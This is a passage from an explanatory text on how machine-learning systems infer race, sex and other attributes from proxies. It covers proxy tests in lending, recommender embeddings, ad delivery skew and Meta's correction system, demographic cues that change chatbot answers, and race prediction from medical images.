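Since nearly every useful feature has some relationship with race or sex, developers need to decide how strong a relationship is too strong. Barocas, in a 2019 talk titled *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, said there was no obvious way to decide. Interviews with US lenders by Emily Black and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is still true. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and they lack concrete guidance from regulators on where to draw the lines.

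Two common measures of how much a feature reveals about group membership are correlation and *mutual information*. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about group membership, on average across everyone. Like the AUC in the women's college example, both can be low even when a feature reveals a great deal about a few people. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026), Nirek Sharma demonstrated this with simulated features and a group that made up 20% of the records.

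Two features each had a mutual information of 0.014 with group membership. The first had a rare value, found in 1% of records, and 92% of the people with that value belonged to the group. The second was only weakly related to membership across its whole range, and even in its most revealing tenth, only 31% of people were members. A cut-off based on mutual information would treat the two features alike, although only the first comes close to identifying anyone as a member.

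Correlation can also miss information that a feature carries about group membership. In another simulated feature, members were concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of the range, where they made up 91% of the records. The correlation was 0.02 because membership neither rose nor fell steadily along the range. The AUC was 0.52 for the same reason.

Mutual information can also mislead because it counts evidence against membership in a group as much as evidence for it. In the Adult income data, being born in the United States has more mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than any other value does, although only 1% of people born there belong to the group. Being born in the Philippines scores lower, even though 95% of people born there belong to it.

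### A test for the most revealing region

Sharma's test, mentioned in the first section, flags a feature if the group's share of any region of that feature reaches a threshold. Each category of a feature such as occupation is a region. For a numerical feature such as income, the developer divides the range into bands, for example ten bands with equal numbers of people. The size of the regions matters because with one person per region, some region would always consist entirely of group members, and with a single region, the test would only measure the group's share of the population.

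A fixed threshold, such as 95%, would treat groups unequally. The reason lies in the same rule that combined the five cues:

odds of membership in the region = Bayes factor × odds of membership in the population

The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence as how many times more likely members are than non-members to fall in the region. If 95% of the people in the region are members, the odds of membership there are 19 to 1. When the group is half the population, the starting odds are 1, so reaching 95% takes a Bayes factor of 19. When the group is 3% of the population, the starting odds are 0.03 / 0.97, so it takes a Bayes factor of about 614. A feature could therefore be quite strong evidence of membership in a small group and still pass the 95% test.

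Sharma instead fixes the Bayes factor, B, and lets the threshold vary with the group's share of the population, π:

threshold = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

| Group's share of the population | Bayes factor needed to reach 95% | Threshold when B is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

In the Adult data, with B set at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged work in private households, where 94% of the 242 workers were women. It did not flag "married", although 89% of the 22,379 people in that category were men, because men already made up two-thirds of the data. By contrast, "married" scores about 25 times higher than private household work on mutual information. The test works better for a developer worried about a few people whom the model can identify, but it misses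 an important feature if the worry is how much the model can learn about everyone.

Two proxies can be backed by equally strong evidence but differ in how reliably they identify members of a group. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the racial category "other", although only 20% of the people born there belonged to it. That is a large increase over the category's 0.8% share of the data, but a model that classified everyone born there as "other" would be wrong about 80% of them.

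The test applies only to simple proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. Each of the five cues in the earlier example has a Bayes factor of 2 and would pass easily, but their combined Bayes factor is 32. A developer could therefore test each feature separately, find that all of them pass, and still have a model that can infer the attribute.

Lenders face another difficulty because they have to run the test on estimated race. Suppose an estimator gives members of a racial group an average probability of 0.9 of belonging to it, and non-members 0.1. A region where 95% of people are members will then appear to have 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, so it will fall below a 95% threshold and pass the test. Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to compensate. This works only if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested, so it fails for ZIP code, one of the most familiar proxies,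 when the estimates come from BISG, which itself uses addresses.

Developers also choose B. Sharma suggests that they be guided by features reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. That would make the test consistent with current practice, but it would not show that current practice is strict enough. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research. Upstart has applied for patents on some of the methods, including one that adjusts a flagged feature instead of deleting it.

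### Do proxy features cause unfair results by themselves?

Ceccon and colleagues ran eight tests on seven datasets, described in part in the first section, which offer some evidence on how much proxy features matter compared with other flaws in the data. They changed the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and also tried removing the group from the training data.

In each group, the model correctly identified some share of the people whose true label was favourable. The gap in the table is the advantaged group's share minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points. The second column shows how well the other features predicted the protected attribute.

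| Dataset and attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap with original data | Gap with the group left out of training | Gap with all favourable labels in the group changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 6 | 48 |
| Adult income, marital status | 0.989 | 36 | 29 | 63 |
| Community crime rates, ethnicity | 0.985 | 33 | 28 | 67 |
| Adult income, sex | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.895 | 9 | 11 | 28 |
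| German credit, age | 0.794 | 7 | 6 | 25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.694 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Folktables employment, ethnicity | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Leaving the disadvantaged group out of training had surprisingly little effect. The gap grew by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight tests. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a fifth of the group's favourable labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out than to train on it. The evidence for this is weak, because although leaving it out narrowed the gap in six tests, the change in five of them was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

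In the original data, strong proxies did not by themselves produce a large gap. Sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the X-rays, yet the gap was 1 point. Race was much harder to predict in the reoffending data, where the gap was 17 points. The mixture formula suggests that the gap also depends on how much outcome rates differ between groups. About 41% of the men and 40% of the women in the X-ray data had a recorded condition, so knowing a patient's sex would hardly have changed the prediction. In the Adult data, 45% of married people but only 7% of the others had high incomes, so inferring marital status can improve a model's predictions.

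Wrong labels create such a difference even where none existed. After the team changed the labels, the gap grew by 27 to 47 points in the four tests with the strongest proxies and by 18 or 19 in the next two, but hardly changed in the last two. Eight tests are too few to rule out other explanations, and the original labels may contain biases of their own. But the pattern agrees with the more direct evidence from removing features one at a time within a dataset.

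A small gap sometimes meant that the model did worse for both groups. In the Folktables, reoffending and German credit data, the false labels made the model miss more people in the advantaged group as well. The features contained too little information about group membership for the model to confine the error to the people whose labels were wrong, so it spread part of the error to everyone else.

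## What do clicks, names and writing style reveal about a person?

Recommender systems, which choose films, products or posts for people, work mostly from records of behaviour. Like a surname or an address, these records can reveal a user's gender, age or race, but they are harder to recognise as personal information.

A recommender typically compresses each user's thousands of clicks into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. In a simple film recommender, every film also has a list of the same length. The system predicts how much a user will like a film by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If a user's list is (0.8, −0.3) and a film's is (1.0, 0.5), the score is 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.3) × 0.5, or 0.65. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts both lists until the scores fit what users watched.

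People who watch the same films end up with similar embeddings. If men and women watch somewhat different films, their embeddings will differ on average, even if the system has no data on gender. Someone who has the embeddings and knows the gender of a few users can train a second model to predict the gender of the rest. This is redundant encoding again, but the numbers in an embedding have no names or fixed meanings, so a developer cannot look through them for a suspicious feature to delete.

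### Likes, ratings and comments

In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used Facebook Likes to predict users' personal characteristics. They took a table showing which of 55,000 items each user had liked and reduced it to 100 numbers per user, according to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, an article on psychological testing. They based their predictions on these numbers. According to the abstract, which Data Science Lab reproduces, the model distinguished Black from White Americans in 95% of cases, gay from heterosexual men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. These figures are AUCs, so they do not mean that 88% of the men the model would label as gay are gay.

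Likes predict some other characteristics, such as income, less accurately. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. The correlation between predicted and actual income was up to 0.43, so the predictions accounted for at most about 18% of the variation in income.

*Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites several studies that recovered private attributes from the user embeddings of recommender systems, and notes that this has led other researchers to develop ways of removing the attributes. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) instead inferred attributes from the lists of items recommended to each user. On MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, its best results were 76% accuracy for gender, 47% for age (in seven bands) and 21% for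 occupation (out of 21). About 72% of MovieLens users are men, so always guessing "male" would be nearly as accurate for gender. The age result is stronger evidence that these lists reveal personal attributes, since the largest age band contains only about 35% of users.

Writing style carries similar information. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, converted more than a million Reddit comments into embeddings and trained simple classifiers to predict facts that the commenters had stated about themselves elsewhere on the site. Gender, age and living in the United States were easier to predict than personality type. The effects were modest, even though Agarwalla and Sayer had selected the most promising combinations of forum and attribute in advance. For gender, the classifiers' average macro F1 score, which averages performance over the groups, was 0.25 higher than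 that of a program that always gave the most common answer. When two groups are equally large, such a program scores only 0.33 and tossing a coin scores 0.5, so a gain of 0.25 would mean a score just under 0.6.

### How an ad for everyone reaches a skewed audience

In online advertising, these differences in behaviour can affect who hears about a job or a home. The advertiser chooses who is allowed to see an ad, but the platform decides which of those people do see it. Each time there is space to show a user an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to rank them:

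total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a job ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score of zero, and the best competing ad has a total value of 0.09. If the predicted chance of a click is 1.0% for Tom and 0.8% for Jane, the job ad's total value is 0.10 for Tom and 0.08 for Jane, so only Tom sees it.

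Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by buying different Facebook ads aimed at the same audience and recording who saw them. Over 80% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ads were men, and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ads were women. When the researchers made the images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square, delivery still depended on which image was hidden there, so users' reactions were not the main cause. Facebook's software had probably classified the image and predicted from its content who would be interested.

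Ali and colleagues found the same problem with real job ads. The campaign group Global Witness later ran a similar test, also without targeting ads by gender. The table gives results from both, and those from Ali and colleagues are their most extreme cases.

| Job advertised | Test | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lumber industry | Ali and colleagues | 90% men, 72% White |
| Supermarket cashier | Ali and colleagues | 85% women |
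| Taxi company | Ali and colleagues | 75% Black |
| Mechanic | Global Witness | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | Global Witness | 95% women |
| Pilot | Global Witness | 75% men |
| Psychologist | Global Witness | 77% women |

Predictions about users explain only part of the skew. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was over 55% male with a very low budget and under 45% male with a high one. Advertisers tend to compete harder for women, so a low-budget campaign loses more of the auctions to reach them. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, mention another explanation, that groups actually respond to an ad at different rates. In that case, even a perfectly accurate model would produce a skewed audience.

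Differences in qualifications could also make a job ad more relevant to one group. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) controlled for this by comparing ads for jobs that required the same qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. It found a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, so online advertising does not inevitably produce such skew.

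Race is harder to study because Meta does not report it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, worked around this with voter records that list race. They built audiences in which all the White people lived in one set of regions and all the Black people in another, so Meta's location reports showed which group had seen an ad. They then advertised three pairs of colleges, each with one for-profit and one public college. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14% at public ones. With neutral images, Meta showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The difference was larger when the ads used the colleges' own style.

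The two ads in each pair faced the same market conditions, so competition from other advertisers probably doesn't explain the difference. The team suggests that the algorithm learns from the past behaviour of similar users. A Black user may then see more ads for a for-profit college because other Black people clicked on them, or because such colleges targeted Black people in the past.

Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, its Google search ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled as male. Google bases these labels on users' settings or browsing and labels some users "unknown", so measuring the skew also relies on a proxy for gender.

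### Meta's correction

In June 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit over housing ads. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to develop a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The system began running on US housing ads in early 2023, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). Meta later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

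The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads shown over the previous 30 days to people whom the advertiser is targeting. The delivered share is its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 70% of the ad's views go to men, the variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2. To remove it, a fifth of the views would have to move from men to women. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires the variance by gender to be no more than 0.1 for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race to be no more than 0.1 for 81%. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes with BISG, the method described in the last section.

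When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. A model uses the user's embedding and the latest variance, but not the user's gender or race, to predict which change will bring the shares closer together. It can do this only because the embedding contains information about gender and race, so the correction depends on the same leak that helps cause the skew. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the result is no different from using the attributes directly.

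Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of ads. The ads in each pair were identical, but the researchers declared one to be a housing ad, which switched the system on. Without the system, the variance by race was above 0.1 in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the variance was below 0.1 in all 18 and below 0.05 in 15. The variance by gender was below 0.05 in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system, so there was less to correct.

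The researchers did not know Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected ads. This makes the corrected ads look closer to the target than they may have been. But the effect is also clear in the raw figures, where Black users received 60% to 65% of the views of a hair product ad without the system and 43% to 44% with it. When the team declared an ad for the same product as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, so the voluntary version of the system appears to be much weaker.

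With the correction system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more. Another gap is that the settlement counts views instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance.

Court oversight of the settlement was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Corpus and Koenecke described the system as still in use in May 2026. The system does not cover education ads, which are the subject of an ongoing lawsuit in Washington, D.C. A court refused to dismiss that lawsuit in July 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*.

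European authorities have also objected to how Facebook delivers job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That October, France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination and gave Meta three months to act (HRD, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). Meta rejected the French ruling (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

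### Cues in a conversation

Chatbots receive much less data about each user than Facebook does, but in the user's own words. The probability of each word in a language model's answer depends on all the text the model has been given, including the user's name, dialect and earlier messages. The model's training data link many of these cues with particular jobs, places and tastes, so a cue can change the answer to an unrelated question. Researchers call it *implicit personalisation* when a model adapts its answers to characteristics the user never stated.

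Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured this with requests for five film recommendations. Each request followed a short conversation that was either neutral or contained hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American celebration. The team tested five fairly small models with hints for nine groups defined by race, gender or age. Depending on the model, the hints significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the groups. Hints that the user was Black or a child had an effect on every model. Hints that the user was White had no effect on any model, possibly because the models already answer as if an unidentified user were White.

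A chatbot can also carry such cues from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT saves notes about users and draws on them in later chats. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used two accounts to discuss abortion, vaccination and other divisive subjects with ChatGPT. They expressed typically Republican views from one account and typically Democratic views from the other, but never named a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often in its answers to the Republican account, and "democracy" and "global" more often in its answers to the Democratic one. The study is small, and some of the differences may be random.

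Some of this adaptation may be welcome, since tastes in films vary with age and culture. It is harder to defend when the right answer is the same for everyone.

### 14.8 million requests for advice

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, chose questions of that kind. Users described symptoms and asked whether to see a doctor, described a job offer and their experience and asked what salary to request, or described a situation and asked whether it was illegal. The models had to answer with yes, no or a sum in dollars. The team signalled whether the user was Black or White, and male or female, with four kinds of cue:

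- a first name, in a note of the sort that a chatbot's memory feature saves
- dialect, with the question rewritten in African American Vernacular English (this cue applied only to race)
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- an explicit statement of the user's race, gender or both

The team combined the questions with the cues to make 14.8 million prompts, which they used to test GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. For each question, they measured how far a cue shifted the answer from the one the model gave without a cue. They then calculated how closely these shifts matched across questions.

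| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, name and explicit statement | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversation and another kind of cue | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and another kind of cue | 0.49 |

The pattern of answers therefore depended much more on the kind of cue than on the group it was meant to signal. Adding a note with a name, for example, changed the answers in nearly the same way whether the name was typically Black or typically White.

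Models can treat groups unequally and still produce a correlation of 0.98, because a correlation doesn't change when one group's answers all shift by the same amount. For example, it would stay the same if a model suggested $1,000 less to Black users on every question. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average answers for each group. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often produced a clear one.

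The direction of the difference also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, by margins too large to be chance. The direction also changed for gender in eight of the nine. A researcher who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32% of the time about which racial group the model favoured, and 23% of the time about which gender. These figures measure inconsistency rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

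### A name is a leaky proxy too

Researchers who test a chatbot with names use the name as a proxy for group membership. It is a poor proxy because it carries other information, such as social class, and because the model may not connect it with the intended group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of the prompts that said the user was Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with a typically Black name, depending on the list of names. When the cue was earlier conversations instead, no model answered "Black" more than 2% of the time.

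Names can hide a model's racial bias when they are only a weak signal of race. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by $1,239 on average between prompts where it guessed that the user was Black and prompts where it guessed White. If a Black name leads to the guess "Black" 20% of the time and the guess accounts for the whole difference, using Black names would change the average suggestion by only about $250. An auditor who relied on names could then conclude that race hardly affects the model's suggestions.

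Other studies have found clear effects of names. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite research in which chatbots made strong cultural assumptions about users with Korean, Indian or Russian names. Both sets of results can be right, because an open-ended question leaves more room for such assumptions than a yes-or-no legal question, and the names signalled different things.

The evidence on dialect is more consistent. Yan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which dialect alone led language models to propose harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases and to assign people less prestigious jobs. Tonneau and colleagues also found that dialect changed answers in ways that other cues did not. However, they could compare dialect only with standard English, which both White and Black people use.

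But a model can respond to dialect without inferring the user's race. OLMo2 never guessed that a user writing in the dialect was Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of the other two models. One reason may be that rewriting a question in dialect changes its vocabulary and sentence structure. Reading difficulty, which varied with the kind of cue, helped to predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and subject. Someone who writes in the dialect gets the same unequal answer whatever the cause, but the cause affects who else is at risk. A model that reacts to wording may treat a Black user who writes in standard English no differently from a White one, so an audit that uses only names would miss the problem.

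## How do image models read gender, race and identity from unintended cues?

Photographs and medical scans carry unintended information, as clicks and names do, but a developer can't remove it by deleting a field. An image is a grid of brightness and colour values, and clues to a person's gender or race can be spread across all of it. To find these clues, researchers hide or distort part of each image, train a new classifier on the altered images, and measure how well it still predicts gender or race.

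### Taking a photograph apart

Meister and colleagues did the most thorough analysis of this kind, using COCO, the collection of everyday photographs described in the first section. They trained and tested a separate classifier for each way of altering the images.

| What the classifier received | AUC for perceived gender |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
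| Scene, with the person's exact outline filled in | 79.6% |
| List of the objects in the photograph | 75.4% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| Scene, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
| White rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the photograph | 58.0% |
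| Centre of the person's position | 51.5% |

The person's appearance is by far the strongest clue, since removing the background barely lowers the AUC. But other clues remain when the person is hidden. Filling in their exact outline still shows their shape, including clothing and hair length. Covering them with a rectangle hides their shape but still shows the scene and how much of the image they fill. Women fill 18% of the image on average and men 13%, because photographs of women are more often close-ups.

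The body points mark joints and facial features, so they keep the pose but leave out clothing and hair. When Meister and colleagues also removed differences in size and position, the AUC fell from 64.8% to 58.0%, so pose alone gives some information about gender. The poses the classifier rated most likely to be male showed people in action, such as playing a sport, while those it rated most likely to be female showed people standing still.

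The colour result is the most surprising because the classifier received only three numbers per photograph. Meister and colleagues suggest that colour helps because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are close to the camera and have lighter skin. Another test supports the idea that colour itself is the clue. When the team shrank the photographs to 28 by 28 pixels, the AUC was 61.9% in colour but only 51.9% in black and white.

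Objects in the scene also help predict gender. Hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears were associated with women, and skateboards, ties and snowboards with men. Weak cues from many kinds of object added up. A classifier given only the presence or absence of ten randomly chosen kinds of object predicted gender with an AUC of 58.0%, which rose to 66.8% with thirty kinds.

The clues also appear outside COCO. A classifier trained on COCO photographs with a rectangle over the person had an AUC of 60.7% on OpenImages, another large collection. One trained on OpenImages did only slightly better, at 63.3%.

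### What an eraser removes

Some developers try to prevent bias by erasing whatever reveals gender. In an *adversarial* method, one network alters the image so that a second network predicts gender from it less accurately, while the second is trained to predict it better. Meister and colleagues applied such a method, designed by Wang and colleagues, to COCO and checked which pixels it erased. Of these, 76.8% belonged to the background and the rest to people. On average, the method erased a fifth of the background, including parts that a model might need to recognise objects.

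The 76.8% figure shows that a method meant to hide a person's gender can destroy much of the scene, because the scene also reveals gender. This does not mean that the method ignored people, since a person fills less than a fifth of a typical photograph and erasing pixels at random would probably take an even larger share from the background.

Meister and colleagues do not claim that these cues cause harm, or that a model trained for another task will pick them up. They also accept that some differences between photographs of men and women may be harmless or worth keeping.

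They question what a "gender classifier" predicts, since its output may depend on who is most likely to hold an umbrella or be photographed running. This objection is strongest for classifiers given images that don't show the person clearly. Given whole photographs, their own classifier was more confident about people in less stereotypical settings, such as a woman playing tennis, and it had an AUC of 91.2% on OpenImages without further training.

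### Race in X-rays

Nobody has fully identified the cues that let neural networks predict a patient's race from medical images, whereas the cues in a photograph are easy to understand once someone points them out. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. It stayed between 0.91 and 0.98 when the team tested each network on a collection from another hospital system. The networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96), neck X-rays (0.91) and mammograms (0.81).

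The team then tested possible explanations by predicting race from other facts about the patients, without the images.

| Information used instead of the image | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the images do. The networks did just as well on X-rays in which doctors had found nothing wrong, and among patients of similar weight or age. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team also dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears. The networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95.

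A network trained on patients with the same mix of diseases in each racial group predicted race with an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more to these predictions than the written diagnoses suggest, although balancing the groups may also have lowered the AUC by leaving fewer images for training.

Gichoya and colleagues could not locate the information about race by distorting the images. When they used a filter that removes broad shapes and keeps only fine texture, the networks still predicted race well from images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), the team divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC for identifying White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. A single square from the top row was enough for 0.87 or 0.88, while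 the least informative square, at the bottom centre, gave 0.60. The information is encoded redundantly within each image, so covering up part of the X-ray does little to remove it.

### What the networks may be detecting

*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could identify race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey in an X-ray, without their positions. The best model distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77. The counts contain no anatomical shapes, but they can still reflect body build and how staff took the X-ray.

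Differences in how staff take X-rays are a plausible source of the racial signal. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter which found that technical factors, such as the direction from which the machine views the patient, contribute substantially to it. Staff often take X-rays from the front when patients are too ill to stand, so the direction can differ between groups whose health or care differs. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing sets of medical images, attributes the prediction of race largely to such non-biological factors.

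Technical settings may help models predict race from X-rays, but they probably don't account for all of the signal. Burns and colleagues trained a network on whole X-rays taken with one model of machine at the same voltage and similar exposure, and its AUC was still 0.99. Gichoya and colleagues found that race remained predictable within a single hospital and with a single type of equipment.

Networks predict race much less accurately from heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a network on ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested it on patients at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 and age to within about nine years, but its AUC for race was only 0.63 to 0.71.

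Duffy and colleagues then showed how a network can appear to recognise race by recognising something else. They built datasets in which, for example, 80% of the White patients and 20% of the other patients were men. For a cue that is either present or absent, such as being male, the AUC is

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of White patients with the cue − share of other patients with the cue)

A network that identified sex perfectly and predicted race from sex alone would have an AUC for race of 0.80 in this dataset. As the team made the imbalance more extreme, the AUC for race rose to about 0.85, which was also the network's AUC for sex. Changing the mix of ages had a similar effect.

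In the hospital's real data, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men. Sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.52, so it explains very little. But the rates of many illnesses also differed between the groups, and a list of these illnesses predicted whether a patient was White with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as networks trained on the hospital's ultrasound videos. Such differences could explain most of the ultrasound result. They are a much less convincing explanation for chest X-rays, where the known differences between patients gave an AUC of 0.65 and the images gave more than 0.95.

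Networks trained to diagnose disease can also contain information about race, but estimates of how much vary widely. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to find disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and used its internal features to predict race. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test with the same public X-ray collection and type of network, and got an average AUC of 0.64. Their figure may be lower because they used only frontal views and one X-ray per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. Neither result shows whether the diagnoses depend on race.

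### Brain scans and skin lesions

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) reported what they believe is the first classification of race from brain MRI. They used three public datasets and two kinds of network. The networks' F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group, were 0.97 to 0.99 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants, who were much rarer in the data. The scores for sex were about 0.9.

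A brain scan depends on both the brain and the scanner. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) separated the two with software that turns each scan into an image of the anatomy and a list of numbers describing the contrast, which reflects the scanner and its settings. They then predicted sex and race from the image and the numbers separately. The figures below combine the three datasets and average the accuracy across groups, so guessing would score 50%.

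| Input | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 96% | 91% |
| Anatomy | 96% | 93% |
| Contrast | 78% | 68% |

Models trained on one dataset and tested on another predicted race with 82% to 99% accuracy from the anatomy, but only 50% to 70% from the contrast. Scanner settings therefore seem to reveal race mainly through local patterns, such as one site scanning more Black participants than another. The evidence on chest X-rays is different, and making scanners more uniform would probably remove less of the information about race from brain scans than from chest X-rays.

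The separation was imperfect. A simple model given the anatomy images could still pick the right group of scanners and settings out of 15 in 42.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% by guessing. The data also included few Black participants, with only 84 among the 1,626 people in one dataset. Duffy and colleagues warn against treating the prediction of race as evidence that racial categories reflect distinct biological features. Age, illness and living conditions all affect the brain, and the Black and White volunteers in a study may differ in any of them.

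The evidence on skin lesions is less direct, because it concerns differences in performance between groups and doesn't show that a network can tell a patient's sex or age from a lesion. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, varied the proportions of men and women, and of younger and older people, in the data used to train cancer classifiers. Adding male patients improved the results for men, even when most patients in the training data were women. Classifiers did best on the youngest patients whatever the mix of ages in training. The gap between men and women therefore seems to come mainly from the balance of the data, while the age gap must have some other cause.

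### Recognising the person instead of the forgery

A model can also learn cues that identify individual people. Deepfake detectors, which are trained to tell real videos of faces from manipulated ones, are the clearest example.

A common kind of deepfake replaces the face in a video with another person's. The swap usually loses some of each person's recognisable features, so the fake face doesn't quite match either of them. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Implicit Identity Leakage* that the real and fake videos in a training set therefore show somewhat different "people". A detector can score well by learning which faces appear in the real videos, without learning to spot traces of manipulation, but this doesn't help it with faces it has never seen.

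Dong and colleagues first tested whether deepfake detectors learn people's identities. They froze several detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and fake videos, and trained a simple classifier to name the person from each detector's internal features. The classifiers succeeded to varying degrees, even for people in two collections that were not used to train the detectors.

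To find out whether identity affected the detectors' decisions, the team divided each image into a grid and split the detector's score into parts:

score = baseline + sum of each square's separate effect + combined effect of all the squares

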